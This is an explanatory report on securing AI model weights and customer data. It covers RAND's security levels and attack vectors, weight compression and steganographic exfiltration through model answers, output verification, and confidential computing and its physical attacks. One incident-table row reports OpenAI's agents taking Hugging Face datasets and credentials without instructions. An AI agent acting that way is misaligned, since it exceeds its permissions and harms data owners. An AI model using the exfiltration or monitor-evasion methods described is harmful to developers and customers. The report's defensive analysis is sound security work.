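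| Case | What the taker got | Who did it | How it is known | Link to critical services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | More than 500 files on chips and data centres | Linwei Ding, an employee | Criminal trial | None known |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Complete weights | Probably someone with approved access | The files appeared online | None known |
| OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | Details of the company's technology | An unidentified hacker | Anonymous sources in the press | None known |
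| Mercor, 2026 | Company and user data; possibly customers' datasets | Attackers who came in through LiteLLM | Mercor's confirmation; press reports for the rest | None known |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model | A small online group with a contractor's access | Bloomberg's report | None known; the group reportedly avoided cyber tasks |
| Braintrust, May 2026 | Probably customers' keys to AI models | Unknown | Company notice | None known |
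| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Some internal datasets and several credentials | OpenAI's agents, without instructions to do so | Reports by both companies | None known |
| Distillation of Claude, 2026 | Answers to 28.8 million queries | Alibaba, according to Anthropic | Anthropic's own records | Indirect: it could improve models that attackers can download |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Keys, billing details, datasets and possibly unfinished models | A criminal group in the first breach; unclear in the second | Notices from Fireworks and its customers | Uber lost drivers' personal data, but no operational data is known to be involved |
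| Cursor, October 2026 | Agents' session records, then credentials | An unidentified attacker using a key exposed by Fireworks | Cursor's disclosure | None known, though tampered tools could reach a utility's suppliers |
| Resold access, 2026 | Use of models at the victims' expense | Several criminal groups | Investigations by Google and Wiz | Transport companies were among the victims, but the reported harm was financial |
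| OpenAI's conference room, September 2026 | Possibly recorded conversations | An engineer, charged but not convicted | FBI complaint and OpenAI's statement | None known |

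## How much security does it take to stop each kind of thief?

Good routine security keeps amateurs from stealing model weights, and a company that works on the problem for a year can probably make theft hard for a criminal group. Experts disagree about whether any company can stop the most capable states. Much of this thinking comes from RAND's 2024 framework, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which lists the ways to steal a model and estimates which attackers could use each one. It describes five levels of protection, SL1 to SL5, to match its five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5.

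### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND calls each method an attack vector. It listed a method if it found evidence that somebody had used it in a real attack, though not necessarily on an AI company. It also included some that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few state techniques that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

The 38 vectors fall into nine categories. The table gives one example from each, with RAND's scores for that vector.

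| Category | Vectors | Example | Score, OC1 to OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a flaw that already has a fix: the breach of the password manager LastPass began with one fixed more than two years earlier | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Using exposed login details, as Cursor's attacker did | 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Relying on a deliberate weakness, such as the one in GEA-1, an encryption method for early mobile data | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 |
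| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a wrong setting: Microsoft's AI researchers once exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data by accident | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Working out weights from a model's answers: researchers recovered a part of several OpenAI models this way | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching a computer with no network connection: 17 families of malware have done it with USB devices | 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 |
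| Physical access | 7 | Walking in: thieves posing as night cleaners put keystroke recorders on computers at a London bank | 1, 1, 3, 3, 4 |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through equipment: thieves reached the retailer Target's network through its heating and cooling system | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery: US authorities arrested two Navy sailors in 2023, accused of selling military information to China | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 |

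A score of 1 means an attack has up to a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. The scores describe one operation by the most capable attacker in the class against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights. A state that scores 5 for exposed credentials would usually still have to combine several vectors to get the weights, so the score isn't its chance of stealing them.

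RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and the others came mainly from government, the security industry and independent AI research. They gave estimates, commented on RAND's provisional scores, and debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors because RAND asked them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. The final scores are a rough consensus rather than a calculated average. RAND overruled experts only when they called an attack infeasible for a class of attackers that had already carried it out.

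RAND treats an attack as feasible for a class of attacker if it scores above 1. By that measure, 10 attacks are feasible for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The one attack feasible only for OC5 is a military takeover of the data centre. The biggest jump is between OC2, a lone professional, and OC3, which covers criminal groups and the company's own employees.

### What the five levels require

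RAND generally assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it prevents, then adjusted the results with the experts. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

- SL1, against amateurs: The company encrypts the weights, restricts and logs access to them, requires a second proof of identity at login, and usually installs software updates within two weeks. One person can be the whole security team.
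- SL2, against capable professionals: The weights stay on servers and never on staff laptops. The company tracks every copy, gives staff physical security keys, has outsiders review its security, and runs a programme for reporting flaws.
- SL3, against criminal groups and insiders: Staff can use the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person, and both people and automated systems watch for unusual behaviour.
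- SL4, against most state operations: The company isolates the stored weights and builds its most important protections into hardware, including transfer limits and confidential computing, because it no longer trusts software alone. It also vets its investors and hires people who have dealt with intelligence agencies.
- SL5, against the top-priority operations of the most capable states: Apart from copies in production use, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection. The company supervises everyone who enters, makes its own hardware and software or buys from extremely reliable suppliers, and puts security well ahead of keeping the service running.

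The number of independent layers of security also doubles from level to level, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had an even chance of getting past each layer, two layers would let through 25 percent of attempts, four about 6 percent, and eight about 0.4 percent. These percentages hold only if the layers are independent. Three layers maintained by the same administrator, for example, may not be, because that person may be able to switch off all three.

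Extra layers of security don't help against a thief who can avoid them. RAND gives the example of a company with otherwise comprehensive security that has left a second, less secure copy of the weights elsewhere. Strict control of copies begins at SL2, and RAND considers it a precondition for many other forms of security. RAND also recommends finishing one level before spending heavily on the next, because the cost and effort rise significantly with each level.

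### A bribed engineer at each level

RAND estimates that a criminal group has a 60 to 80 percent chance of success with bribery at a company with basic security. The group might offer money to an engineer who works with the company's best model every day. One reason this can work is that the engineer may not realise the money is a bribe. The group can pose as a start-up that pays people to try its new product or, if the engineer thinks AI companies are too secretive, as a campaign for openness.

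The table shows the main controls that would affect this engineer. The last column is a judgement about what they leave open.

| Level | Controls added | What the engineer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Accounts with the least access the job needs; a log of who opened the weights | Copy the weights, if the job requires access, and perhaps be identified later |
| SL2 | Weights only on servers; monitoring of copies; logs of all sensitive actions | Copy them from the server, at a greater risk of being noticed |
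| SL3 | Copy-resistant software; approval by several people; a programme to detect insider threats | Recruit a colleague, or look for a flaw in the software |
| SL4 | No personal devices near the weights; logs protected by hardware; occasional tests of employees' integrity | Pass on small secrets, such as how the defences work |
| SL5 | Supervision of everyone with access; rigorous inspection of devices; protection for staff who handle sensitive material | Very little alone, but something as part of a larger operation |

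SL2 would make the theft riskier, but RAND doesn't count insiders among the threats SL2 is meant to stop, and calls them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. SL3 makes a bigger difference because one person's cooperation is no longer enough. If one engineer in ten would take the money, the chance that two chosen at random both would is only one in a hundred. A briber would choose more carefully, but each additional person approached might report the attempt.

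SL5's protection for staff addresses threats rather than bribes. RAND gives extortion the same scores as bribery for every class of attacker. A capable state can also train its own person and get them hired. RAND scores this at 1 for a criminal group, 3 for a standard state operation and 5 for a top-priority one. Dual approval and monitoring still work against a planted employee, but it would be better to avoid hiring the person, which depends on vetting.

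### Turning SL3 into a list of controls

RAND described its 2024 levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a security team still had to work out many of the details. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, is much closer to a checklist. It contains 262 controls against organised crime and insiders, which a company can introduce in stages over six to twelve months. (That period is a design goal and not a record of how long any company has taken.)

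The controls are adapted from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls that many organisations with high security needs already use. RAND directed them at 31 attack vectors that it considers highly feasible, an average of more than eight controls per vector, though one control can help against several. The 2024 scores would give only 29 feasible vectors for OC3, so RAND must have since changed its list or its estimates.

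Using an existing catalogue lets a company that already follows it see which controls it has and which are new, without learning a second system. But a long checklist can draw attention away from the company's particular weaknesses, a risk RAND acknowledged in 2024 for any prescriptive framework.

### Why SL5 has to start years early

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft of a standard, drew on security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and government. After an update in June 2026, it had 43 controls in 10 families.

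These also build on NIST's catalogue, whose entries often have blanks for the organisation to fill in. One entry, for example, limits unescorted access to a facility to people with an authorisation that the organisation chooses. Thiergart and colleagues fill in this blank with the highest of five staff clearance levels. They also require two authorised people to be present at all times and visiting technicians to be escorted continuously.

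The design is a network with no outside connections that contains "weight enclaves" for the most sensitive models. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only software that the company has tested and signed. Researchers and AI models doing research can try new code in the wider network but not in an enclave.

The task force wants companies to have the option of working this way from 2028, and to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore covers only the parts that take longest to prepare.

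Rooms that hold the weights, or any computer that can reach the weights over the network, need unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, normally with no windows. They also need soundproofing, double-door entrances that control who gets in, and shielding against the faint radio signals from computers. Thiergart and colleagues want the shielding designed into the building from the start as far as possible. A company that has just finished an ordinary data centre can't easily add a continuous metal barrier around machines that are already running.

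Secure hardware takes years to develop because a chip's security features have to be part of its design before manufacturing begins. AI companies rarely make their own processors, so they have to persuade a supplier to include these features while the design can still change. If they wait until the chips are on sale, they can only choose from existing products, and Thiergart and colleagues find that current AI processors fall short of what SL5 requires.

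Staff vetting is slow for legal as well as practical reasons. Under the draft, employees would complete a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances, with interviews for the most sensitive jobs and new checks every 13 to 18 months. But a company can consult only the sources that the law lets private employers use, so it may miss things that a government would find. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting can be good enough against the most capable states. If it can't, companies may need classified contracts, access to government information or new legislation, all of which take time to arrange.

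The isolation could also greatly hinder AI development. Transfers above a set limit have to travel between enclaves on encrypted drives, so training one model across several sites might become infeasible. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their open questions and ask for better ideas.

The schedule is also a problem. The draft says SL5 is mainly for a company close to automating AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. If OpenAI and the task force both meet their targets, SL5 may be ready at about the same time as the model it is meant to protect, or a year later.

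### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

A rival can also steal a developer's techniques and design knowledge for building models, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "algorithmic insights". These insights are valuable because they make training cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months.

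Weights are large files that a company can keep in a few places, but an insight may exist in code, meeting notes, chat messages and several people's heads at once. An insight can also fit on a single page of notes. A terabyte of weights is more than 300 million times the size of a 3-kilobyte page, so a limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of the weights for years wouldn't slow the theft of the page. An employee can also give an insight away accidentally, in a conference talk or in conversation with a friend.

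Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors and define a separate set of five security levels for insights. The experts they consulted rated human and organisational weaknesses as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, including amateurs. By contrast, in the 2024 scores for weights, amateurs had a low chance of success with every vector in the human intelligence category.

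The main proposed remedy is compartmentalization, dividing up information so that few people know a whole method and few computers hold it. This is a small burden at the lower two levels. At the upper two, it could mean isolated offices, government-style vetting, and restrictions on travel and communication for researchers. Many of them would presumably dislike this, and it could slow progress, which often depends on people hearing about each other's work. A company might therefore reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

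Protecting weights before algorithmic insights would be a sensible order of priorities for preventing sabotage. A thief with the weights needs only enough hardware to run the model, while a thief with an insight still has to train one, which takes data, expertise and a lot of computing power. Insight theft therefore mainly helps a rival developer or a state with its own AI industry. But it has the best public evidence of any kind of theft, including the break-in at OpenAI's staff forum and Linwei Ding's thefts from Google, although Ding's files contained related know-how rather than algorithms.

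### How reliable are the estimates?

The scores are expert opinions. According to RAND, the experts largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 but much less about OC4 and OC5, the attackers who matter most. Their views on working out a model's weights from its answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. They shared a concern about insiders, but only two of the 32 people interviewed were insider-threat specialists.

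RAND can reply that its list rests on real attacks and that any bias probably understates the threat. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Better data would be hard to get because victims often don't disclose attacks and successful spies keep their operations secret.

A more serious gap is that the scores only describe attacks on a company at SL1. RAND says a system at SL3 can "likely" thwart an OC3 attack, but does not estimate how far SL3 reduces the 60 to 80 percent chance for bribery, or any other score. The scores are therefore useful for deciding which attacks to prepare for, but much less useful for calculating how safe a company is once it has prepared. Companies could measure some of this by trying to steal their own weights, both by hand and automatically, as RAND wants them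 to do at SL4. The results would be better evidence than more interviews.

The estimates are also getting old. RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change very rapidly, including social engineering, password cracking and distillation. It gave distillation a score of only 2 for criminal groups and for standard state operations. If Anthropic's accusations are right, companies have since distilled models with millions of queries, so that score may now be too low.

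The seven did not include finding zero-day flaws, the area where AI has changed most. RAND gave a lone professional a 20 to 40 percent chance of finding and using one, but GPT-6 Astra has since found such flaws in a well-protected browser. A $10,000 operation with a model like that is still classed as OC2 but may be able to do what only an OC3 operation could do in 2024. A company that chose SL2 based on the old scores should probably reconsider that choice.

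### Can any company keep out a determined state?

Some of the experts thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, while others thought that SL3 would be enough against any attacker. RAND does not settle the matter, but its examples support the first view, since they include breaches of several American intelligence agencies, which have more money and legal powers than an AI company. RAND also assumes that the attacker is a foreign state acting in secret. A company would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government.

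Security can help without being perfect. Even the most capable states can run only a handful of top-priority operations at a time, so if robbing a company requires one, a state has to give up something else to do it. Most possible thieves are not top states, and a criminal group is more likely than an intelligence agency to sell a stolen copy to someone reckless.

Delaying a theft also has value, because free models have recently trailed the best private ones by only about four to seven months. If better security makes a state take an extra six months to steal a model, most of that model's advantage over a free download will be gone by the time the theft succeeds. Delay helps less when the model is an unusual jump in ability that free models take longer to match.

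A fair objection to the higher levels is that they can slow down research. The experts argued most about measures that would do this, such as cutting the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen or fewer. Some said the weights could never be secure without such a cut, and others said it was unnecessary or impossible. RAND's compromise is to let more people use the weights through software that stops them from copying the files. This seems sensible, but it makes the security of that software extremely important.

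### Does the framework protect customers' data?

RAND limited its 2024 work to the theft of weights and left out training data, misuse of ordinary accounts, and tampering with models. An attacker who alters the model inside a utility's maintenance assistant might cause more trouble than one who copies it. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes protections against hidden changes to a model, at levels equivalent to RAND's SL4 and SL5.

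Context data is harder to protect than weights. RAND thinks weights can be protected because most people who use a model never need to read them, so a company can lock the files away and release only the model's answers. But a water company's diagrams are useful to its technicians only if they and the assistant can read them. The company can't put those diagrams behind eight layers of security and still expect a technician to use them for an urgent pump repair on a Sunday night.

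Many of RAND's measures at SL1 to SL3 protect a company's whole network. Security keys, timely software updates, supplier reviews and a programme to detect insiders would therefore make conversations harder to steal too. RAND also has a separate category for sensitive assets other than weights, and the SL5 draft specifically lists a model's inputs and outputs among the assets to protect. However, Thiergart and colleagues are concerned with inputs that could corrupt a model and outputs that could help somebody copy it, not with what either might reveal about a customer.

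A utility can therefore learn little about the security of its own documents from a high security level for weights. A developer could protect its best model at SL4 while an outside supplier stores customers' conversations with only basic security, and a thief looking for a plant's diagrams would target the supplier.

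## Which technical measures keep weights and context data from being copied in usable form?

Developers can make weights slow to copy, and they can encrypt them so that a copy is useless without the key. Encryption can also protect context data, but slowing down copying does little for it, because a thief can send a diagram or a password in seconds.

### Size as a defence

After breaking into a server, a thief still has to send the weights out over the network. Suppose the security team would notice outgoing traffic above a certain rate. The theft then takes at least:

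transfer time = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ highest outgoing rate that escapes notice

A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each comes to 8 trillion bits:

- at 1 megabit per second, the transfer takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days;
- at 1 gigabit per second, it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

A competent security team has a fair chance of finding an intruder within 93 days, but it could easily miss one who needs only 2.2 hours on a Saturday night. A thief who controls the server might switch off a traffic limit set in its software, so RAND's SL4 includes hardware limits.

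Small models get almost no protection from their size. At 1 megabit per second, copying a water company's anomaly detector with 10 million parameters at 8 bits would take 80 seconds, and copying a 5-megabyte piping diagram would take 40. Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* that a tampered wireless device could leak small models through its ordinary Wi-Fi signals. The largest of their four models took less than two hours to leak. Their prototype had no AI chip, so they supplied the weights to it separately. A real thief would have to tamper with the device before the victim bought it.

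### How far can a thief compress the weights?

A thief can also shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. Developers usually stop at 8 or 4 bits per parameter because the compressed model still has to run well. A thief can compress much further because the copy doesn't have to work until it reaches the thief's own hardware, where more training can repair some of the damage.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed two small open-weight models from Alibaba, retrained each one briefly, and tested both on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

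| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B (7 billion parameters) | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per parameter. (Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, but 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14.) The larger model lost 22 points at 1.5 bits, a poor result for a thief, perhaps partly because the researchers retrained it on only 50 million tokens, compared with a billion for the smaller one. Even a billion tokens is about 0.01 percent of the text that Alibaba used to train the original, so a thief could retrain on much more.

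Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress. They report that Meta's Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter. However, they only measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and didn't run a full evaluation of the compressed model. The 160-fold figure is a reason for more research, but the threat has not yet been demonstrated.

If a trillion-parameter model could still work after being compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, the 93-day transfer would take about 13 days. At 0.1 bits per parameter, it would take 28 hours. But an exam of short questions may understate how much compression harms a model's ability to carry out a long cyberattack, where one bad step can ruin the attempt.

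### Hiding the weights in ordinary answers

A provider can block most outgoing traffic from a model's server, but it has to let the model's answers through to customers. An attacker who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography, and collect them through fake customer accounts.

Brown and colleagues estimated how long this would take for a model roughly the size they assume for GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. They assume that the thief has up to 200,000 fake accounts and that hidden data makes up at most a tenth of each answer. The times below use those upper limits, with and without the 32-fold compression they assume.

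| What each account receives per day | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

A longer theft is also riskier for the thief. If the chance of detection is the same every day:

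chance of finishing unnoticed = (1 − daily chance of detection)^days

If the chance of detection is 0.1 percent a day, as Brown and colleagues assume, a text-only theft would have an 83 percent chance of success with compression and about 0.2 percent without it. That daily chance is a guess, and at 1 percent a day the theft with compression would succeed only about 15 percent of the time.

These figures are close to the best case for a thief. The 200,000 accounts are eight times as many as Anthropic says Alibaba used for distillation. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation ignores how extra activity makes detection more likely. Compressing the weights also uses computing power on the victim's servers, which somebody might notice.

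The calculation also suggests a fairly simple way to delay theft of the weights. Because text carries so little data, a provider can let only text leave the servers that hold the weights, and produce images, audio and video elsewhere. Brown and colleagues recommend this kind of separation, along with strict upload limits.

They also tested changes to the model itself:

- Training a model to resist compression had a modest effect, making it 3 to 10 percent harder to compress.
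- A provider can keep altering the weights in ways that cancel out, so the model gives the same answers but fragments stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers found a cheap way around this for a single layer of a model. Recovering a whole model seemed much harder.
- A watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights, can record when and where a copy originated. It took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived further training.

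Brown and colleagues consider the watermark the most promising of these because it requires few resources and is fairly robust. However, they didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. A watermark helps an owner trace a stolen copy that turns up, but it can't prevent the theft. If a saboteur kept the copy private, the owner couldn't check it for the mark.

### Checking the answers

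A provider can search a model's answers for long strings of numbers or strange wording, but an attacker can avoid detection by hiding data in the choice between natural-sounding words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes recalculating the answers instead.

Their method relies on the way language models write. For each token, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token, and the software uses a random-looking number to choose one. That number comes from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the model, the conversation and the seed can therefore repeat the choice:

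1. The main server writes an answer using a seed that the attacker can't choose.
2. A separate, trusted server receives the conversation, the answer and the seed.
3. The trusted server calculates which tokens the model should have chosen.
4. It flags the answer if the actual tokens are too unlikely.

The trusted server can typically check text 3 to 10 times as fast as it could write it, because it already has the finished text and can process all of it at once.

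The match is not always exact, because processors round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, and rounding can decide between two tokens that are almost tied. The check has to tolerate these differences, which leaves the attacker a little room to hide data. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues reduced that room to less than 0.5 percent of what it would otherwise be. At a site that sends out a terabyte of answers a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

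Compression would undo part of this gain. If the thief could shrink the model from 8 bits per parameter to 1.15, the 200 days would become about 29. A provider that wants 200 days of protection should therefore plan for the compressed size of its model.

The rate of false alarms is uncertain, because Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 1 percent in one place and as 0.01 percent in another. For every million items checked, investigators would face up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and 100 at the second.

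The method also depends on keeping the attacker out of the trusted server. That server needs its own copy of the weights, which creates another place to steal them from, but the provider can tightly restrict the server's traffic because it only has to report whether an answer passed. The check does not stop a thief who takes a backup or carries out a drive. Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, which are much smaller than frontier models.

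Output checking is a weak defence for context data. In the one-terabyte example, an attacker could still send out about 5 gigabytes a day undetected. That is very little compared with a frontier model's weights, but it could easily include every diagram a water company owns.

### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption at rest protects stored files, so a stolen drive is useless without the key. Encryption in transit protects data as it crosses a network. Both are routine. But a processor can't do ordinary calculations on encrypted numbers, so a standard server decrypts the weights and the user's prompt before it runs the model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the cloud company's software, another customer on the same machine or someone with physical access may then be able to read the decrypted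 weights and prompt.

Encryption in use is meant to close this gap. Confidential computing provides it in three steps:

1. **Isolated memory.** The server's main processor creates a protected virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. It encrypts that machine's memory with keys the cloud company's software never receives. The graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the AI calculations, switch to a matching protected mode, and the hardware encrypts data that passes between the processors.
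2. **Attestation.** The hardware calculates a short code from the software it has loaded, which would change if anybody altered the software. It signs the code with a secret key that outsiders can trace to the chip's manufacturer. The owner of the weights can then check that the server is running an approved program on genuine hardware.
3. **Release of keys.** The weights arrive encrypted. If the attestation is correct, the owner's key service sends the decryption key to the protected machine. Otherwise the server has only an unreadable file.

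*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that the GPU's protected memory relies on access controls rather than encryption. Leaving the data unencrypted keeps the calculations fast, but someone who got around the controls could read the weights.

### What it does for users' data

Confidential computing can protect a customer's prompts the same way it protects the developer's weights. Suppose a technician at the fictional Alder Valley Water asks an assistant about an emergency shutdown and attaches a piping diagram. The utility's software can check the attestation, then encrypt the question and the diagram so that only the approved program can read them. The program encrypts the answer before sending it back. An administrator at the cloud company would see that Alder Valley used the service, but not what the technician asked.

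Most measures for protecting weights lack this advantage, which could make a hosted assistant acceptable to a utility that would otherwise refuse one. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Security Priorities* that businesses in regulated industries increasingly ask for this kind of assurance.

However, attestation shows which program is running, not whether it is safe. If the approved program copies every prompt into an ordinary log, a thief can steal the log. Attackers can also use stolen passwords and prompt injection, which exploit what the approved program is allowed to do. Search indexes and stored conversations need their own encryption when they are kept outside the protected machine, as Notion's lost transcripts probably were.

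Gekker and colleagues ranked priorities for AI security with help from more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research, and confidential computing came fourth in importance. Microsoft and OpenAI are working on it together, as are Amazon and Anthropic. But Gekker and colleagues describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and working products. Companies still have trouble managing keys on a large scale, and failures are hard to investigate because the machines are meant to prevent anyone from looking inside.

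### How much speed does it cost?

Two recent studies compared the same Nvidia hardware with and without confidential computing.

| Study | Processor | Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Answering, with well-tuned software | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Answering, with standard software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
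| Yin and Wang | B300 | Answering | 13–27% |

Both studies found that the GPU's own calculations ran at almost normal speed (99.8 percent in Yin and Wang's measurements). The delay comes mainly from moving data in and out of the GPU, because each transfer goes through an encrypted channel with a fixed setup time. Software that makes many small transfers therefore slows down most. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work that also identified these transfers as an important cause of delay on an older Nvidia processor.

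Much of the loss is avoidable. Changing one software setting recovered 57 percent of it in one of Yin and Wang's tests. A better way of loading the weights cut the start-up time for a model with 120 billion parameters from 287 seconds to 8.4.

Each team works for a company involved in confidential computing, and Yin and Wang warn that most of their headline results come from single runs. Still, the two studies agree on the cause of the slowdown and give a fairly clear range for its size. A provider that loses 3 percent of its speed needs about 3 percent more servers to do the same work, while one that loses 27 percent needs about 37 percent more. The smaller increase is easy to justify for a sensitive model, but the larger one would be a serious expense for a company that spends billions on servers.

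These studies measured speed rather than security, but Yin and Wang did note one weakness in the proof that customers receive. A large model runs on several GPUs, and on the B300 system the cloud company's software controls the connections between them. Customers can't yet use attestation to verify this software or its settings.

### Physical attacks on protected hardware

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published several attacks on confidential computing that use a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Both attacks worked on an older type of memory and used equipment that cost between $50 and $1,000.

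TEE.fail followed in October and extended this kind of attack to the newer memory in current servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations on fully updated machines. With these keys, they could also defeat Nvidia's protection and run AI workloads without it.

A thief could use stolen signing keys to undermine the second step of confidential computing by making an unprotected server look like a protected one. The developer's key service would then send the decryption key to the thief, and a water company might send its diagrams to the same server.

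The attacker must have physical access to a server, as SecurityWeek points out. Even RAND's OC1 amateurs could afford the equipment, but most would lack the expertise and a way into the data centre. A dishonest data centre employee or a state that controls the site would be more likely to succeed.

The manufacturers don't consider this a failure of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), which responds to the work from KU Leuven and Birmingham, gives the same reason for not planning a fix. This is consistent with what both companies had promised. But many customers want confidential computing because they don't fully trust the server operator, who has physical access to the machines. Until the hardware improves, developers still need locked rooms, inspections and trustworthy staff.

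### Secure weight modules

A more ambitious idea is to build a device that never releases the weights, which Gekker and colleagues call a secure weight module. It would store the model and do all its calculations inside a sealed, tamper-resistant case. It would accept prompts and return answers, but its hardware would have no command for reading the weights.

A secure weight module would differ from confidential computing mainly in having fewer parts that must work correctly. Even the most advanced protected server depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in one of them may expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, drivers or other general-purpose software. Its designers could separate the memory that holds the weights from the memory that handles prompts, and add an independent monitor to detect invalid operations. Its simplicity would also make it easier to check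 mathematically for mistakes.

Nobody has built a secure module for the weights of a frontier model. Similar devices already protect encryption keys, but they contain fairly simple chips, and a weight module would need the computing power of a full GPU. Gekker and colleagues report estimates of 18 months to four years for developing tamper resistance against the most capable states, and say the complete device is probably several years from production. They aim for a slowdown of less than 10 percent.

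Even a perfect module would leave some routes open. The planned device only runs finished models, so a thief could still take the weights during training or before somebody loads them. A thief could also distill the model from its answers. To make that harder, the module might give less detailed answers, add small random changes or watch for suspicious patterns of questions, but Gekker and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem for many uses of AI. (Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI companies and could benefit from some of the agenda's other recommendations.)

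A module that protects weights would not necessarily protect a customer's documents. Prompts and answers have to pass in and out of the module, and the water company still has to protect them on its own systems.

### Scrambling the memory

Unencrypted weights remain in GPU memory even under confidential computing, so a thief who copied that memory directly might be able to rebuild the model. Standard software makes this easier by storing the weights in large, orderly blocks. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) presents software that breaks up this order by loading the model's layers in a random sequence and scattering the pieces around the GPU's memory, while keeping a map so that the model still works normally. The software also sends harmless extra traffic over the connection to the GPU, which slows down anyone trying to copy data over that connection.

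Jain and colleagues tested it against two known kinds of attack:

- When they copied a GPU's memory from an ordinary system, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time.
- They simulated an eavesdropper on the connection to the GPU, using a small model that sorts items into two categories. CloakLM reduced the accuracy of the stolen copy from about 90 percent to about 50 percent, no better than tossing a coin.

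The extra traffic also increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. That would rarely be long enough for anyone to respond, so the scrambling matters much more than the delay.

CloakLM did not measurably slow answers when it scrambled the memory only occasionally. It added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte. If that rate held for a one-terabyte model, start-up would take about 18 minutes longer, which is tolerable for a server that then runs for weeks. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters.

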